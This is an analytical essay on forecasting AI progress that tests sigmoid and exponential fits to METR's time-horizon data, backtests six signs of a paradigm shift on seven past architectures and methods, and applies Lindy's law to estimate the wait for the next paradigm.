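Early in a logistic curve, growth is approximately exponential, and the limit L and midpoint m affect it only through L × e^(−km), where k is the growth rate. Doubling the limit and moving the midpoint one doubling time later therefore gives nearly the same early curve. With a doubling time of 4 months, a limit ten times as high moves the midpoint only about 13 months later.

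The ceiling starts to show in the data when the S-curve falls measurably below the exponential. The percentage shortfall equals the share of the ceiling already reached, so a technology at 10% of its limit is 10% below the exponential. The table applies this to a horizon that initially doubles every 4 months, with the same measurement error as before.

| Share of ceiling reached | Time relative to midpoint | Shortfall below the exponential | Shortfall in standard errors of one result |
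|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 months before | 10% | 0.3 |
| 25% | 6 months before | 25% | 0.8 |
| 50% | at the midpoint | 50% | 2 |
| 75% | 6 months after | 75% | 4 |

With data this noisy, a single result can't reveal the bend until about the midpoint, though several results together would reveal it somewhat earlier. If the midpoint had been in June 2025, the best model that November should have reached less than half the level predicted by the earlier exponential. But METR described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released that month, as an on-trend improvement over GPT-5.

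*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis of the task results by other analysts, fitted four curves to the trend, including one that levels off, and found that all four matched the existing data equally well. The plain exponential predicted that the horizon would reach 125 years of human work between mid-2031 and late 2033, while an accelerating curve predicted that it would do so between mid-2028 and early 2032. Ge and colleagues were therefore right that the chart could not rule out a plateau, but they had no good basis in the same data for predicting when one would occur.

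### The forecast against later results

The simple sigmoid soon failed. An S-curve past its midpoint is above half its ceiling. This one was past its midpoint in November 2025, when it passed close to 162 minutes, so its ceiling was probably under 5.5 hours, and about 6 hours at most given the reported error. The dataset in Ge and colleagues' February paper ends with a November 2025 model, so it leaves out Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added to its chart that December at about five hours. Later in February, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The central estimate was twice the ceiling, though the lower end of the interval was still under it.

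In January, Cotra predicted that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with 15 hours at the low end of the likely range. Within two months she considered that forecast much too conservative. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its test had too few long tasks.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses the paper as its leading example of a common error, assuming that exponential growth is about to level off. It cites solar power, where forecasters have repeatedly expected installations to level off, but installations have kept growing. Exponential growth must end eventually, but there is no reason for it to end in the year someone analyses it.

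The two-part model is harder to judge because it matched METR's exponential until July 2026, but its ceiling can be roughly estimated. Starting from 162 minutes in November 2025 and doubling every seven months, the exponential reaches about 5.6 hours in early July 2026. By then the model's base curve is nearly flat and its reasoning curve is just past its midpoint, so the total could grow to only a little more than twice that, or around a dozen hours. Opus 4.6 had reached that level by February 2026.

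*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's chart in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old set, and it found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. So more than four months after the forecasts were due to diverge, the plateau had not appeared.

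The forecast would have been easier to test if the paper had specified beforehand what kind of advance would count as a breakthrough. Because the forecast assumed no further breakthrough, a defender could argue that the faster pretraining progress of 2026 was one. But if any continued growth counts as proof of a breakthrough, no result could count against the model.

### A possible second break

Some measures suggest that progress sped up again in late 2025. METR examined this at Anthropic with access to internal data. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.) The earlier period already includes reasoning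 models, so this would be a second acceleration. METR attributed most of it to AI doing research, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

*TasteVal* used a Chow scan to look for trend breaks across models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5. It found one in the compute multiplier, one of its two summary measures, on 11 December 2025. The other measure, the performance multiplier, showed its largest change on the same date, but a change that large would turn up by chance 12% of the time, so *TasteVal* kept a single trend for it. The matching dates make a real change more likely, though both measures come from the same models on the same benchmark.

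Even a clear second break would not show what caused it. Faster progress could come from a new training method, better pretraining, more compute, or AI systems doing more of the research. In 2024 a forecaster could at least connect the acceleration to a published change in how developers trained their models, but explaining the later acceleration depends largely on evidence that outsiders can't see.

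A break in these lines may also fail to carry over to ordinary work. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI systems designed to be useful. Epoch AI also tried six models on its own staff's work, and even the two that lead the ECI fell short of what it expects from an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

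Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further, using data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, horizons estimated from the ECI were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a strong objection to reading a benchmark horizon as the length of job an AI system can do unaided. It is weaker evidence on whether the trend broke, because a line can change slope at any level. Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. But four months is a short time for measuring a slope. In the worked example, a real change of pace would have only about a 15% chance of being detected in that time.

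## Could the four advances have been classified when they appeared?

It took more than a year of trend data to confirm the break that came with reasoning models, and even then the data did not show its cause. A forecaster who wants an earlier answer has to judge the advance itself from its first paper, its reviews and early attempts to replicate it. A backtest can show how well this works by judging each advance using only what was public within about a year of its appearance, then comparing the verdict with what happened later.

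The backtest looks for six signs:

- better results than the old method at equal compute
- an advantage that grows with scale
- removal of a bottleneck that researchers already knew about
- a new input that developers can scale
- a good fit with existing hardware
- gains across unrelated tasks

Answering this question also requires cases where the excitement was excessive, because a sign that appears in every celebrated paper can't distinguish a paradigm shift from an incremental extension. The control group is capsule networks (2017), the state-space model Mamba (2023) and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (2024), each of which researchers hailed as a possible successor to a dominant design.

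### The transformer in 2017

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the transformer as a translation system in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). They measured quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches human ones, and estimated the training compute of each rival. These are their English-to-German results.

| Model | BLEU | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
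| GNMT + RL, Google's LSTM system | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10^19 |
| ConvS2S, a convolutional network | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10^18 |
| LSTMs with a mixture of experts | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10^19 |
| Several ConvS2S models combined | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10^19 |
| Transformer, small | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Transformer, large | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

The large transformer used the same compute as Google's system and scored 3.8 points higher. The small one used about a twenty-third as much compute as the best combination of older models and still outscored it. The results were less one-sided on French, where the small transformer scored 38.1, below every rival single model with a listed compute figure, though those models had used 30 to 45 times as much compute.

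The paper also explained the advantage. Because a recurrent network such as an LSTM reads one word at a time, extra processors can't speed up its work on a sentence, whereas attention can use them. For a sentence of n words, with each word stored as d numbers, the work per layer is roughly

attention: n² × d
recurrent network: n × d²

With 50 words and d = 512, attention needs about 1.3 million operations and the recurrent network about 13 million. The recurrent network also needs 50 successive steps, while attention needs a fixed number regardless of sentence length. But at 2,000 words, attention needs about four times as many operations as the recurrent network. Mamba was later designed to address this weakness.

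Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues had already added attention to recurrent translation systems in 2014, and the transformer's designers removed the recurrent part. The reviews published by the conference, NIPS (2017), show how hard it was to tell whether this was a new principle. One reviewer called the approach strikingly different but wrote that "none of the underlying techniques here are strikingly novel in themselves". Another called the architecture entirely novel. The first reviewer also wrote that the work was already "the talk of the community" and that many people were trying to replicate it.

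The reviewers probably saw weaker results than those in the table. One put the improvement at about 1 BLEU point, which fits the German score of 27.5 in the conference proceedings abstract.

None of the three reviews discussed whether the transformer's advantage would grow with compute, and the paper contained little evidence on the question. It trained transformers at two compute budgets but did not train the rival models at matching ones, so nobody could compare how quickly each improved with compute. Years later, Gundlach and colleagues measured this and found that transformers improved faster.

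Evidence of the transformer's generality came sooner. The paper included one unrelated task, working out the grammatical structure of English sentences, and the transformer beat all but one of the earlier systems with very little tuning. In June 2018, a year after the transformer appeared, OpenAI released its first GPT model, a transformer trained to predict the text of books. After a little further training, it set records on 9 of 12 tests of language understanding. Its average score fell when OpenAI's researchers replaced the transformer with an LSTM.

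A careful observer in mid-2018 could therefore have called the transformer a large advance with a new mechanism for handling text. The best reason to expect a change in returns was indirect. Developers will probably train larger models if a design lets them use many more processors at once.

### Mixture of experts, 26 years after its invention

Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton published the idea of a mixture of experts in 1991, in a paper that *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) cites. A backtest dated to 1991 would have had little to score, because networks were tiny then and nobody needed to save compute by leaving most of a network idle.

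The revival came in January 2017, five months before the transformer paper, and Noam Shazeer co-wrote both. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) placed a layer of experts between two LSTM layers. They raised the number of experts from 4 to 4,096 but kept the compute per word constant by using only 4 for each word. On a dataset of about a billion words, the largest model's perplexity was 24% lower than that of ordinary models with the same compute.

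They then trained models on 100 billion words. The best one had 65,536 experts and a perplexity 39% below that of the matched LSTM. Extra experts helped more after 100 billion words of training than after 10 billion. So the mixture-of-experts paper, unlike the transformer paper, contained direct evidence that its method's advantage grew with scale.

The hardware was a harder problem. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips researchers use to train neural networks, are much faster at arithmetic than at choosing between branches of a program. They also work efficiently only on large batches. If a batch has 1,000 words and each goes to 4 of 4,096 experts, each expert gets about one word. Shazeer and colleagues solved this by pooling words from many machines before sending them to the experts.

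The solution gave up some of the gain. Their least compute-intensive model slightly beat the best published LSTM with 6% of the operations per word, or about 17 times fewer. But the LSTM took 59 hours on 32 GPUs and the new model took 15 hours on 16, so it used only about 8 times fewer GPU-hours. The two ratios differ partly because the operation counts leave out the network's final layer, which takes a lot of computation.

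The method also improved translation. One model covering 12 language pairs beat the equivalent model without experts on 11 of them. But both tests involved text, so the evidence for the method's generality was weaker than the evidence for the transformer's a year later.

By these signs, mixture of experts looked at least as promising as the transformer. But the best-known language models of the next three years, including GPT-3, did not use it, and the LSTMs it had been built into soon became obsolete. Google's researchers moved the experts into transformers and built a model with over a trillion parameters in 2021, and by 2026 the method was common in large models. The early evidence correctly indicated that the method was promising, but it would have misled anyone who used it to predict how quickly the method would be adopted.

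### RLHF in 2017 and 2022

Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published the modern form of RLHF in June 2017, the same month as the transformer. They tested it on simulated robots and Atari video games, not language models, and people compared pairs of clips a second or two long. A simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 comparisons, although nobody had written a formula for a good backflip. On standard robot tasks, 700 comparisons produced results close to those of ordinary reinforcement learning with the true score. The Atari results were mixed.

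An observer in 2018 would have seen a promising way to specify goals, but no sign that it would matter for language. Better evidence came in 2020, when OpenAI researchers used the method to train models to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred these summaries to those of much larger models trained by imitation.

InstructGPT followed in January 2022, and OpenAI immediately made it the default for its paying developers. OpenAI reported at the time that people preferred its smallest version to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times as large. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI also suggested that the training mostly unlocked abilities GPT-3 already had, because it used so little compute. Later evidence supports a similar conclusion.

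The evidence from the rest of 2022 was mixed. In April, researchers at Anthropic reported that RLHF made small models worse at standard tests and large ones somewhat better. In October, researchers reported that a model's quality falls if developers optimise it too hard against the same reward model. At the end of November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with much the same method, and a million people signed up within five days.

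Popularity was the strongest signal and the most misleading one for forecasting capabilities. Millions of people were using a capable language model for the first time, so it looked to them like a sudden jump in ability. Much of the change, though, was in ease of use.

### Test-time compute before and after o1

Test-time compute was foreseeable further in advance than the other three advances. In 2021 Andy Jones trained programs to play the board game Hex, varying the compute spent on training and the compute spent searching for each move. Each tenfold increase in training compute let a program reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search compute.

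Board games are a favourable case, because a program can explore moves under exact rules and the winner is always clear. In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google published evidence from language, using a method called chain-of-thought prompting. They showed a model eight worked examples that spelled out the reasoning and asked it to answer new questions in the same way. On a set of school mathematics problems, the 540-billion-parameter model PaLM went from 18% correct to 57%. Small models gained nothing or got worse. Two months later, another Google team had PaLM answer each question 40 times and took the most common answer, which raised the score to 74%.

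In 2023 Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI surveyed several techniques for trading off training compute against inference compute, which models use to produce answers. They found that developers could often cut training compute by roughly a factor of ten by increasing inference compute by a factor of ten or more, though usually over a limited range. So more than a year before o1, a forecaster could have known that inference compute was a second input and roughly how much training compute it could replace. The forecaster would not have known whether training could make models use inference compute much better.

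o1 could have been classified when it appeared, using results OpenAI published in September 2024. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems, while o1 solved 74% in a single attempt and 83% when it took a vote over 64 attempts. OpenAI also published two charts showing that accuracy rose with reinforcement-learning compute and with thinking time.

First reactions were divided. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the model the beginning of a new paradigm but said in the same series of posts that it seemed less impressive after longer use. People who compared o1-preview's answers with GPT-4o's preferred it for programming and mathematics but not for personal writing. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles designed to resist memorisation, o1-preview scored 21%, no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and took far longer.

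The doubts about ARC-AGI lasted three months, until OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on the benchmark in December 2024, and 88% with 172 times as much compute. That is about 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so using more compute at inference worked, but further gains were expensive. A forecaster could have recognised a change in returns by the end of 2024, well before the trend lines showed it.

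### Capsule networks and the hardware lottery

Capsule networks appeared in the same year as the transformer and had a more famous inventor. In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) wanted to replace the convolutional networks that dominated image recognition. A capsule is a small group of neurons that represents an object or part of one. The length of its output vector gives the probability that the object or part is present, and the direction encodes properties such as position and tilt. Low-level capsules send their output to whichever higher-level capsule best agrees with their predictions.

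The case for capsules rested on a limit of convolutional networks. These networks recognise an object wherever it sits in the picture, but they have to learn each new viewpoint from examples, and the number of examples they need grows exponentially with the number of ways the view can change. This resembles the presumptive anomaly that led to the propeller's replacement. But the limit depended on the number of examples, which developers could increase by obtaining more pictures or by stretching and rotating the ones they had.

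The first results for capsule networks were good on handwritten digits. On pairs of overlapping digits, they had an error rate of 5.2%, against 8.1% for a convolutional network with twice as many parameters. When trained on ordinary digits and tested on slightly distorted ones, they got 79% right, against 66% for a convolutional network. Results were weaker on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, where seven capsule networks combined had an error rate of 10.6%. Sabour and colleagues noted that this was about what convolutional networks had achieved when researchers first tried them on those pictures. By 2017 the best convolutional networks had error rates close to 3%.

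"Dynamic Routing Between Capsules" compared the state of capsule research with that of recurrent networks for speech recognition around 2000, when there were sound reasons to favor recurrent networks but they still needed many small insights to beat a mature technology. The comparison was fair, but it could not be tested within a year, and it could be used to excuse almost any new method that performs badly.

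Later work removed much of the advantage. *Capsules with Inverted Dot-Product Attention Routing* (2020) still found that capsules beat a plain convolutional network on overlapping digits. But in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (2021), a convolutional network that processed larger patches of the image did better than capsules on that task. *Efficient-CapsNet* (2021) replaced the original routing with self-attention, the transformer's mechanism. In late 2026 capsules were still a small research topic, and no leading vision system relied on them.

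*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gives a different reason for the failure of capsule networks. Hooker uses the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. She cites a 2019 paper by Paul Barham and Michael Isard, who found that capsule networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. Engineers had tuned those chips for matrix multiplication, and the routing between capsules does not reduce to matrix multiplication.

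Hooker's main example is deep learning. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the field accepted deep networks only about two decades later, once GPUs built for video games turned out to suit them. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

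This makes hardware fit an awkward sign. It is probably a good guide to which ideas will spread in the next few years, because Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and chipmakers prefer to serve methods that already sell. But anyone relying on it in 1990 would have dismissed neural networks. Hardware fit is also self-reinforcing. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, which starts with a rough version of a whole passage and refines it repeatedly.

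Hooker admits that nobody can observe how a failed idea would have done on different hardware. So although capsules clearly failed for a forecaster, who needed to know whether people would adopt them, it is much less clear that they failed as an idea.

### Mamba

Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, went after the transformer's cost on long texts. A state-space model reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a summary of fixed size, called the state:

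new state = A × old state + B × current token
output = C × new state

The computation in a state space model grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas in attention it grows with the square of the length. Earlier state space models used the same matrices A, B and C for every token, so they could not vary what they kept in memory according to the token. Gu and Dao made B, C and the rate at which the state changes depend on the current token. This ruled out the shortcut that had made earlier versions fast, so they designed a replacement around GPU memory.

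Mamba generated text five times as fast as transformers of similar size, and the 3-billion-parameter version matched transformers twice as large. It also beat earlier methods on audio and DNA sequences. The scaling comparison went up only to about a billion parameters.

According to river's *The Rejection of The Mamba Paper at ICLR 2024*, a post on a peer-review forum, reviewers at ICLR, a leading conference, complained that the Mamba paper omitted a strong rival and a standard test on long sequences, and that it measured speed but not memory. Gu and Dao added a comparison with the rival, which Mamba beat, but the conference still rejected the paper, and many researchers were astonished. According to a reply in the thread, another conference accepted the paper later in 2024.

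The reviewers were right to be cautious, though their complaints only partly anticipated the weakness found later. In June 2024 researchers at Nvidia trained Mamba models with 8 billion parameters that matched transformers on many standard tests but did worse when a task required copying or finding details in a long text. Mamba keeps a fixed-size summary of what it has read, so it must discard some information, while attention keeps everything. *LongMamba* (2025) describes the same weakness on long-context tasks.

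Developers responded by combining attention with Mamba. In March 2024 the Israeli company AI21 released Jamba, which has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers and also uses a mixture of experts. Pitorro, Vasylenko and colleagues found in *How Effective Are State Space Models for Machine Translation?* (2024) that adding attention to Mamba improved its translations and its recall of names. IBM and Nvidia later built model families on similar hybrids.

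*Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues) still describes transformers as the standard and says that many models of the newer kind lag in quality. It also argues that test-time compute has made efficient generation more valuable, so demand for Mamba may grow because of a different advance.

Mamba succeeded as a useful component of some transformers, but it did not replace the transformer as its admirers had hoped.

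### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

The third challenger was a proposed replacement for the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the plain network that holds most of the parameters in each transformer layer. An MLP multiplies each input by a learned number, adds the results, and passes the sum through a fixed curve. *KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaced each learned number with a learned curve and simply added the outputs. Each curve is built from G short polynomial pieces, so a KAN has about G times as many parameters as an MLP of the same width and depth.

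They reported that on one differential equation, a small Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) was 100 times as accurate as an MLP with 100 times as many parameters. They also claimed a better scaling law. In their theory, error falls as

error ∝ (number of parameters)^−(k + 1)

where k is the degree of the polynomial pieces, usually 3. Ten times as many parameters would then cut the error by a factor of 10,000. To a forecaster looking for a change in returns, this is about as good as a claim can get.

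The scaling law claimed for KANs had two weaknesses that a reader could see at once. The law counts parameters, not compute, and each KAN parameter takes more compute to use, though this would only shift the line without making it less steep. More seriously, the theorem assumes that the target can be built from smooth functions of one variable. That suits many formulas in physics, but there is little reason to expect it of photographs or text. An early commenter on Gunnar_Zarncke's *KAN* (2024), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, called the paper good but "more hype than substance".

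Less than three months after KANs appeared, *KAN or MLP* (2024) compared them with MLPs at equal parameters or equal FLOPs. KANs did better only at representing formulas, while MLPs generally did better on images, text, sound and standard machine-learning tasks. MLPs given the same kind of polynomial curve matched or beat KANs on formulas too. So the KANs' advantage on formulas came from the curve and didn't require the new architecture.

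The other obstacle was slow training, which Liu and colleagues acknowledged in the abstract of the KAN paper's 2025 conference version. In the same abstract, they claimed better accuracy only for small scientific tasks.

Research on KANs continues in scientific computing and on hybrids with MLPs. *A Unified Benchmark of Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) studies them on differential equations, and *Bridging KAN and MLP* (2025) proposes a mixture of the two designs. But on 12 structured datasets, *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) found that KANs typically had about 16 times as many parameters as MLPs and took over 30 seconds to train, while MLPs rarely took more than 5.

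### Scoring the seven cases

Each case in the table scores 1 point for each clear sign, half a point for each partial one, and nothing for a sign that was absent or untested. The scores for RLHF are based on InstructGPT, and those for test-time compute are based on o1. All the scores are judgements, and several could reasonably be half a point higher or lower.

| Case | Better at equal compute | Grows with scale | Removes a bottleneck | New input | Fits hardware | Unrelated tasks | Total |
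|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Mixture of experts (2017) | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | 4½ |
| RLHF (2022) | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Test-time compute (2024) | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 5 |
| Capsule networks (2017) | ½ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1½ |
| Mamba (2023) | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| KAN (2024) | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Test-time compute gets only half a point at equal compute because each answer uses more compute. Mamba gets half a point for scale because its speed advantage grows with text length, but nobody had shown that its accuracy advantage grows with training compute. Capsule networks' zero for hardware is based partly on the 2019 paper, which falls outside the one-year window, but anyone who trained a capsule network on a GPU in 2018 would have noticed the problem.

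Suppose a forecaster calls any advance with 4 points or more a paradigm shift, in the sense of a change in returns. This rule gives the following result when checked against the later evidence.

| Case | Forecast | Change in returns, judged in late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Shift | Yes, large | Hit |
| Mixture of experts | Shift | Yes, but modest | Weak hit |
| RLHF | Shift | No, a large one-off gain | False alarm |
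| Test-time compute | Shift | Yes, a new input | Hit |
| Capsule networks | No shift | No | Correct |
| Mamba | Shift | No, a component of hybrids | False alarm |
| KAN | No shift | No | Correct |

The signs were good at ruling out capsules and KANs, which had done well mainly on small or specialised problems. They could not separate Mamba from the transformer, because the two have the same total. Raising the threshold to 5 points excludes Mamba, but it also excludes the transformer and mixture of experts, while RLHF still qualifies.

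The transformer's zero for scale is the most important miss in the table. The transformer brought the largest change in returns of the seven, but nobody could see this in its first year because nobody had run the experiment. The comparison that Gundlach and colleagues eventually made needed little compute, so a forecaster could have commissioned it. For KANs, an independent equal-compute test came quickly and was decisive. These two cases suggest that a small matched comparison at several compute budgets is more useful than any of the other signs.

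Removal of a bottleneck barely helps tell the cases apart. Six of the seven get full marks for it, because researchers design new methods to fix known problems and say so in the introduction. Hardware fit distinguishes the cases better, but it mostly predicts adoption.

The date of the forecast also matters. RLHF would have scored poorly in 2018, when it had succeeded in simulated robots but had mixed results in games. KANs would have scored about 3 points on their inventors' claims alone, before independent tests reduced the total to 1.

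### How far the table can be trusted

The table makes the signs look more reliable than they are, because they were chosen after the outcomes were known. "A new input to scale" is on the list largely because test-time compute turned out to be one. A forecaster in 2017 might have chosen resemblance to the brain as a sign, and capsules would have done well on it.

With only seven cases, it is also easy to find a rule that sorts them all correctly. The rule "full marks for results at equal compute, or full marks for a new input" picks out all four famous advances and rejects all three controls. It may be right, but fitting these seven cases is weak evidence for it. Six signs allow 36 simple rules that use one sign or join two with "and" or "or". Even if every entry in the table were decided by a coin toss, the chance that at least one of those rules sorted all seven cases correctly would be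 up to 15%. Allowing half points and adjustable cut-offs raises that chance further.

The table also includes only cases that became famous, either because they mattered (the four advances) or because many people expected them to matter (the controls). It omits hundreds of less celebrated proposals and any advances that deserved attention but never got it. The proportion of shifts among promising papers must be far lower than in this table.

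A cut-off of 4 points flagged all three changes in returns, but also two of the other four cases. Suppose, generously, that these rates hold in general and that 5 of every 100 widely praised methods change the returns to compute. The signs would then flag all 5, along with about 47 of the other 95, so only about one flagged method in ten would actually change the returns. A high score is a good reason to run the matched comparison, but on its own it is weak evidence of a paradigm shift.

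## When should the next paradigm be expected?

The six signs in the backtest apply to an advance that already exists, but many forecasts of advanced AI depend on one that doesn't exist yet. Some researchers think that without a new paradigm, large language models can't become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. People often conclude from this that AGI is too far off to worry about.

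Scott Alexander disputed that conclusion in May 2026 in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He grants for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm and asks how long one would take to arrive.

### Lindy's law and the age of the transformer

Alexander lists the landmarks on the way to current language models: neural networks in the 1950s, the multilayer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, RLHF in 2022 and test-time compute in 2024. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the human brain is one, and probably deep learning too. Sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus usually say the field went wrong with language models and the transformer. The missing paradigm would then be about as big as the transformer, or at most as big as deep learning.

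He estimates the wait with Lindy's law, the rule that something of unknown lifetime is expected to last about as long again as it already has. The numbers follow from one assumption. Suppose the gap between two paradigm shifts lasts L years, and an observer arrives at a random moment in it, when t years have passed. The fraction t/L is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The gap lasts at least s more years if L is at least t + s, which means that t/L is at most t/(t + s). So

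chance that the gap lasts at least s more years = t / (t + s)

If t years have passed since the last shift, the median wait for the next one is another t years, and there is a 25% chance that it comes within t/3 years.

An earlier Astral Codex Ten post illustrated the idea with two geysers, one that last erupted 100,000 years ago and another that last erupted 10 minutes ago. By the formula, the chance of an eruption in the next hour is about 1 in 900 million for the first and 86% for the second. The post also gave a seven-year-old trend a 22% chance of ending within two years, which is 2 / (7 + 2).

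Under this formula the average wait is infinite, because the chance of a very long wait shrinks so slowly, although people often state Lindy's law in terms of the average. If the median wait is nine years, there is a 10% chance that the wait exceeds 81 years.

Alexander applies the rule to the transformer and to deep learning. The table extends it to his other landmarks since 1967, with ages in whole calendar years as he counts them.

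| Last paradigm shift | Age in 2026 (years) | 25% chance of the next within | Median wait | Chance of the next within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 5% |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 16% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 25% |
| RLHF (2022) | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 43% |
| Test-time compute (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 60% |

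Changing only how past shifts are classified therefore moves the three-year forecast from 16% to 60%. Someone who means a change in returns could reasonably count from 2024, because reasoning models gave developers a new input to scale, but someone who means a replacement for the transformer has to count from 2017. These are forecasts of different events, so a short wait for "the next paradigm" doesn't imply a short wait for the particular paradigm a sceptic thinks is missing.

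### How much delay the numbers allow

Alexander concludes that someone who thinks AGI needs another shift as big as the transformer or deep learning should still give a 25% chance that the shift comes within three to five years. He points out that people who expect language models to reach AGI think it will take about that long.

That comparison is between a 25% chance and what is presumably a central estimate. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance within five years if language models are enough. If AGI instead needs a transformer-sized shift, and developers take a year to scale up the new method, the shift has to come within four years. Lindy's law gives this a chance of 4/13, or 31%. The chance of AGI within five years is then at most 31%, because the new paradigm might not be sufficient either. A forecaster who is evenly split on whether AGI needs a new paradigm would end up at about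 40%.

The need for a new paradigm matters much more for shorter forecasts. If the 50% chance applied to the next two years, the shift would have to come within one year, which has a 10% chance. Alexander is right that this need doesn't push AGI into the indefinite future. He also suggests that the new paradigm might arrive too soon to cause significant delay, but that happens in a quarter of cases.

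### A chosen list of events

The law assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment, but people ask about the next paradigm when the current one is in the news. A forecaster who applied the law in October 2024, a month after o1-preview was released, and counted reasoning models as the current paradigm would have got a median wait of one month for the next.

Alexander's list also depends on choices about what to include. It has a 43-year gap between 1967 and 2010, which leaves out the LSTM (1997) and the convolutional network LeNet (1998). Recent advances are probably more likely to make such lists because people still remember them. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, count three major breakthroughs in 14 years: AlexNet in 2012, the transformer in 2017, and large language models, whose expansion they date from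 2022.

One way to test the effect of these choices is to use more than the latest event. Suppose shifts arrive at a constant average rate that the forecaster doesn't know, and that every order of magnitude for the rate seems equally plausible beforehand. If the forecaster counts n landmarks, the earliest of them T years ago, then

chance of no new shift in the next s years = (T / (T + s))^n

With a single landmark this is Lindy's law. The table takes 1955 as the date of Alexander's first landmark.

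| Landmarks counted | n | T (years) | 25% chance of a shift within | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer only | 1 | 9 | 3.0 years | 9.0 years |
| Deep learning and transformer | 2 | 16 | 2.5 years | 6.6 years |
| The three of Lu and colleagues | 3 | 14 | 1.4 years | 3.6 years |
| Alexander's four since 2010 | 4 | 16 | 1.2 years | 3.0 years |
| All six of Alexander's | 6 | 71 | 3.5 years | 8.7 years |

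The median waits range from three to nine years, and nearly all of the variation comes from the choice of landmarks. The choice between Lindy's law and a constant rate matters less in the near term. If the rate is known and the average wait is 13 years, the median is also 9 years, and the chance of a shift within three years is 21%, against 25% under Lindy's law. The difference is larger over long periods. The chance of waiting more than 30 years is 10% at the constant rate and 23% under Lindy's law, which allows for the next idea being very hard to find.

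### More researchers, and AI as a researcher

Alexander considers the objection that easy ideas are found first, so each paradigm should take longer to find than the last. He replies that fields also gain researchers, which tends to keep the time between advances roughly constant. Because AI has grown unusually fast and AI systems will increasingly do research themselves, he treats Lindy's law as a useful upper bound on the wait for the next paradigm.

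Growth in research effort could shorten the expected wait considerably. Suppose, as an invented figure, that effort doubles every three years, and measure the transformer's age in effort instead of years. Yearly effort is then eight times what it was in 2017, and the field would do as much work in the next 2.7 years as it did in the past nine. The median wait falls from 9 years to 2.7, and the 25% point from 3 years to about 13 months. Ideas may get harder to find in the meantime. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate that research productivity across many fields halved roughly every 13 years before language models recently boosted it. Including that decline raises the median wait only to 3.3 years.

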